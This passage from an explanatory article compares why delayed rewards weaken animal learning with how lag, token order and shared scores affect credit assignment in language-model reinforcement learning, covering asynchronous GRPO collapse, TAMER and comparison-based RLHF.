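| 16 | 32 | 64 | 160 | stable |
| 32 | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

The product of the learning rate and the number of updates between refreshes predicts which runs collapsed. All runs with a product of 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ or less were stable, and all runs at 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ or more collapsed. With 32 updates between refreshes and a learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁸, the larger Llama model was still stable after about 1,400 updates. The same lag can therefore be harmless or lead to collapse, depending on the size of the updates.

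A delay gradient in animals usually declines steadily. Here, where two runs with the same learning rate both collapsed, they did so after the same number of updates, even if one had four times the lag of the other. (The timing is approximate. Song and colleagues could date a collapse only to the nearest refresh, and they ran most settings once.)

Old answers can remain useful well past the point where ordinary training has problems. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) traces the collapse of training mainly to tokens that have a negative advantage and that the current model has already become much less likely to write. Making these tokens even less likely destabilises training, but the model can still learn from the rest of the old data. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Accuracy fell for three methods as the number of updates per batch of answers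 rose from 4 to 16, but by the paper's own test, 80 to 95% of the tokens still counted as if the current model had written them.

The update rule also matters. *Enhancing Reasoning for Diffusion LLMs via Distribution Matching Policy Optimization* (2025) studies models that don't have to generate text from left to right. Its method uses a probability ratio that doesn't involve the current model, so the ratio doesn't drift during training. Training remained largely stable with 24 updates on the same batch.

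Lag is the closest thing in model training to a delay that is harmful in itself, but it affects the whole answer. A delay can shift reinforcement from a rat's lever press to its later grooming, but lag doesn't shift credit from the step that solved the problem to the friendly summary that followed.

### Do the tokens in between weaken the credit?

Suppose the model solves the counting problem at token 180 and then writes 1,000 tokens of irrelevant text before it stops. With REINFORCE and one shared advantage, the extra text adds noise but doesn't change the average update to the decisive token. In the earlier example with 500 two-way choices, another 1,000 irrelevant ones would raise the combined noise from 0.56 to about 0.97.

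The noise is still 0.97 if the irrelevant text comes before the decisive step instead of after it. For a rat, the order should matter if competing behaviour is part of the reason delay does harm. If the rat grooms for ten seconds before the press, the food still comes right after the press, but if it grooms for ten seconds afterwards, the food comes right after the grooming.

Token order matters in PPO when γ or λ is below 1. Length matters in the original GRPO, which divides each response's loss by its length, so extra text anywhere in the response weakens every token's update equally.

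When all the actions in a long task share one score, their order doesn't affect the credit or blame each receives either. Zhang points out that if an agent makes a single wrong tool call at turn 3, that call gets the same penalty as the dozens of correct actions after it, even though those actions came closer to the failure.

### When the trainer's reaction time mattered

Clock time did matter in some earlier work, because people gave feedback while the agent was acting. In 2009, W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), in which a person watched an agent and signalled approval or disapproval. But people take time to react, and the agent may have done something else by the time they signal.

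TAMER dealt with this by modelling the trainer's reaction time. Suppose an agent takes a new action every 0.2 seconds, and the trainer's reaction time is equally likely to be anything from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. When the trainer presses the button, the latest action gets no credit, because it is too recent to have caused the press. The three actions before it get a third of the credit each.

Closeness in time mattered here because it was evidence of what the person was responding to, not because the agent's memory faded. The action closest to the signal deserved no credit. Turner's robot with a reward button would need the same kind of correction if the person pressed the button live.

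In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues replaced live feedback with comparisons. People watched two short clips of an agent's behaviour and chose the better one, and a reward model learned from their choices. Because each judgement applied to a whole clip, a person could think for a minute without any risk of it being matched to the wrong moment. But it was still uncertain which part of the clip had made it better.

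Lambert and colleagues describe this work on control problems as an early form of RLHF. Developers later applied the approach to text, with complete answers in place of clips. This removed the problem of reaction time but left it uncertain which part of an answer deserved the credit. Similarly, a thumbs-up on a chatbot's answer applies to that answer whether the user gives it after two seconds or the next morning.

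### Matching the four explanations

The lag in asynchronous training doesn't correspond to any of the four explanations for the effect of delay in animals. Those explanations all concern how a response and its reward become linked. In asynchronous training, the saved record preserves that link, and the lag causes a problem because the model has changed since it wrote the answer.

Each of the four has a partial counterpart elsewhere. The closest counterpart to a conditioned reinforcer is PPO's value function, which keeps learning from the actual scores. Similarly, an animal stops working for a click if food no longer follows it. A process reward model that developers train once and don't update isn't corrected in this way.

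The explanation based on evidence leads to the most useful advice. Without delivering the reward any sooner, a trainer can help a rat by making it clearer which response produced the food, and a developer can help a model by comparing several answers to the same prompt or marking the step that went wrong.

| Why delay weakens learning in animals | Nearest counterpart in model training | Where the match fails | What an animal trainer's experience suggests for models |
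|---|---|---|---|
| The record of the response fades | A γ or λ below 1 in PPO | The fading depends on the number of tokens, and developers can turn it off. The saved text doesn't fade. | Putting rewards close to the steps that earned them can help if λ is low and the value function is poor. Scoring answers sooner doesn't help. |
| Learning depends on signals between the response and the reward | Changes in a value function's predictions, or scores for single steps | The model doesn't perceive these signals. A fixed step scorer keeps its influence even when it no longer predicts success. | Intermediate rewards can help if they predict the outcome, so developers need to keep checking that they do. |
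| The reward strengthens other behaviour during the wait | Irrelevant tokens that share the answer's score | Tokens unrelated to success gain nothing on average, and they add as much noise before the decisive step as after it. | Removing irrelevant actions reduces noise. Removing the ones closest to the reward has no special benefit. |
| A late reward is weaker evidence of its cause | One score for many tokens | The strength of the evidence depends on how many choices share the score and how many answers the program compares, not on time. | Making the cause of the reward clearer should help. Leaving more time between rewards shouldn't. |
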